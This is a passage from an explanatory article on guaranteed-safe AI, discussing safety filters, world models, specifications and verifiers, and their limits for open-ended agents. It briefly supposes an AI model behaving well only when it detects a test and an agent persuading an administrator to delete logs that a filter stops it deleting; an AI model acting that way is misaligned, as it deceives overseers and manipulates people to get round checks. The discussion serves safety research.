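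Finally, the method needs a stop command that is always safe. An agent editing files can usually stop and wait for a person, but a car in the middle of an intersection or a controller balancing a power grid cannot safely stop. A filter for those systems would need a fallback that keeps them operating.

### The case for world models and its limits

The certificate is a small instance of the approach proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. The paper argues that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. In Baheri and Wei's work, the bounded transition probabilities are the world model, the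 unsafe states supply the specification, and the backward calculation is the verifier. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach.

Such a guarantee is attractive because it covers situations that nobody tested, including those in which a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Its assumptions are also explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. The world model can contain a range of possibilities instead of one exact description, and the guarantee holds if the truth is among them.

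Critics object that no adequate model exists for open-ended work. For an assistant that may email a company's customers, a complete list of outcomes would have to include how each customer might react, what they might tell others and what anyone might do as a result. The guarantee may be false if engineers leave outcomes out, but if they allow for every possible outcome, the filter has to forbid the email. Baheri and Wei show that a filter which permits only halting always meets the risk budget, but it prevents the agent from doing any work.

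The specification is just as difficult. A program can check whether a file still exists or a payment exceeds a limit, but it cannot reliably check whether a report misleads its reader. No list of yes-or-no facts about the file system would show this either.

Supporters can reply that an agent does not need a model of the whole world if engineers narrow what it can do. This is convincing when the agent can cause serious harm only through a few calls whose effects can be checked, such as deleting a database, transferring money or changing a generator's setpoint. Grid engineers have equations that help them check the effects of a setpoint, but even their models have left out a neighbor's generators or a plant's real trip settings.

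The reply is much weaker for an agent whose main output is text that people act on. Even if the filter stops the agent from deleting the production logs, the agent could still persuade an administrator to delete them. To account for persuasion, engineers would have to model the administrator, and nobody has a world model of people that could support a comparable proof.
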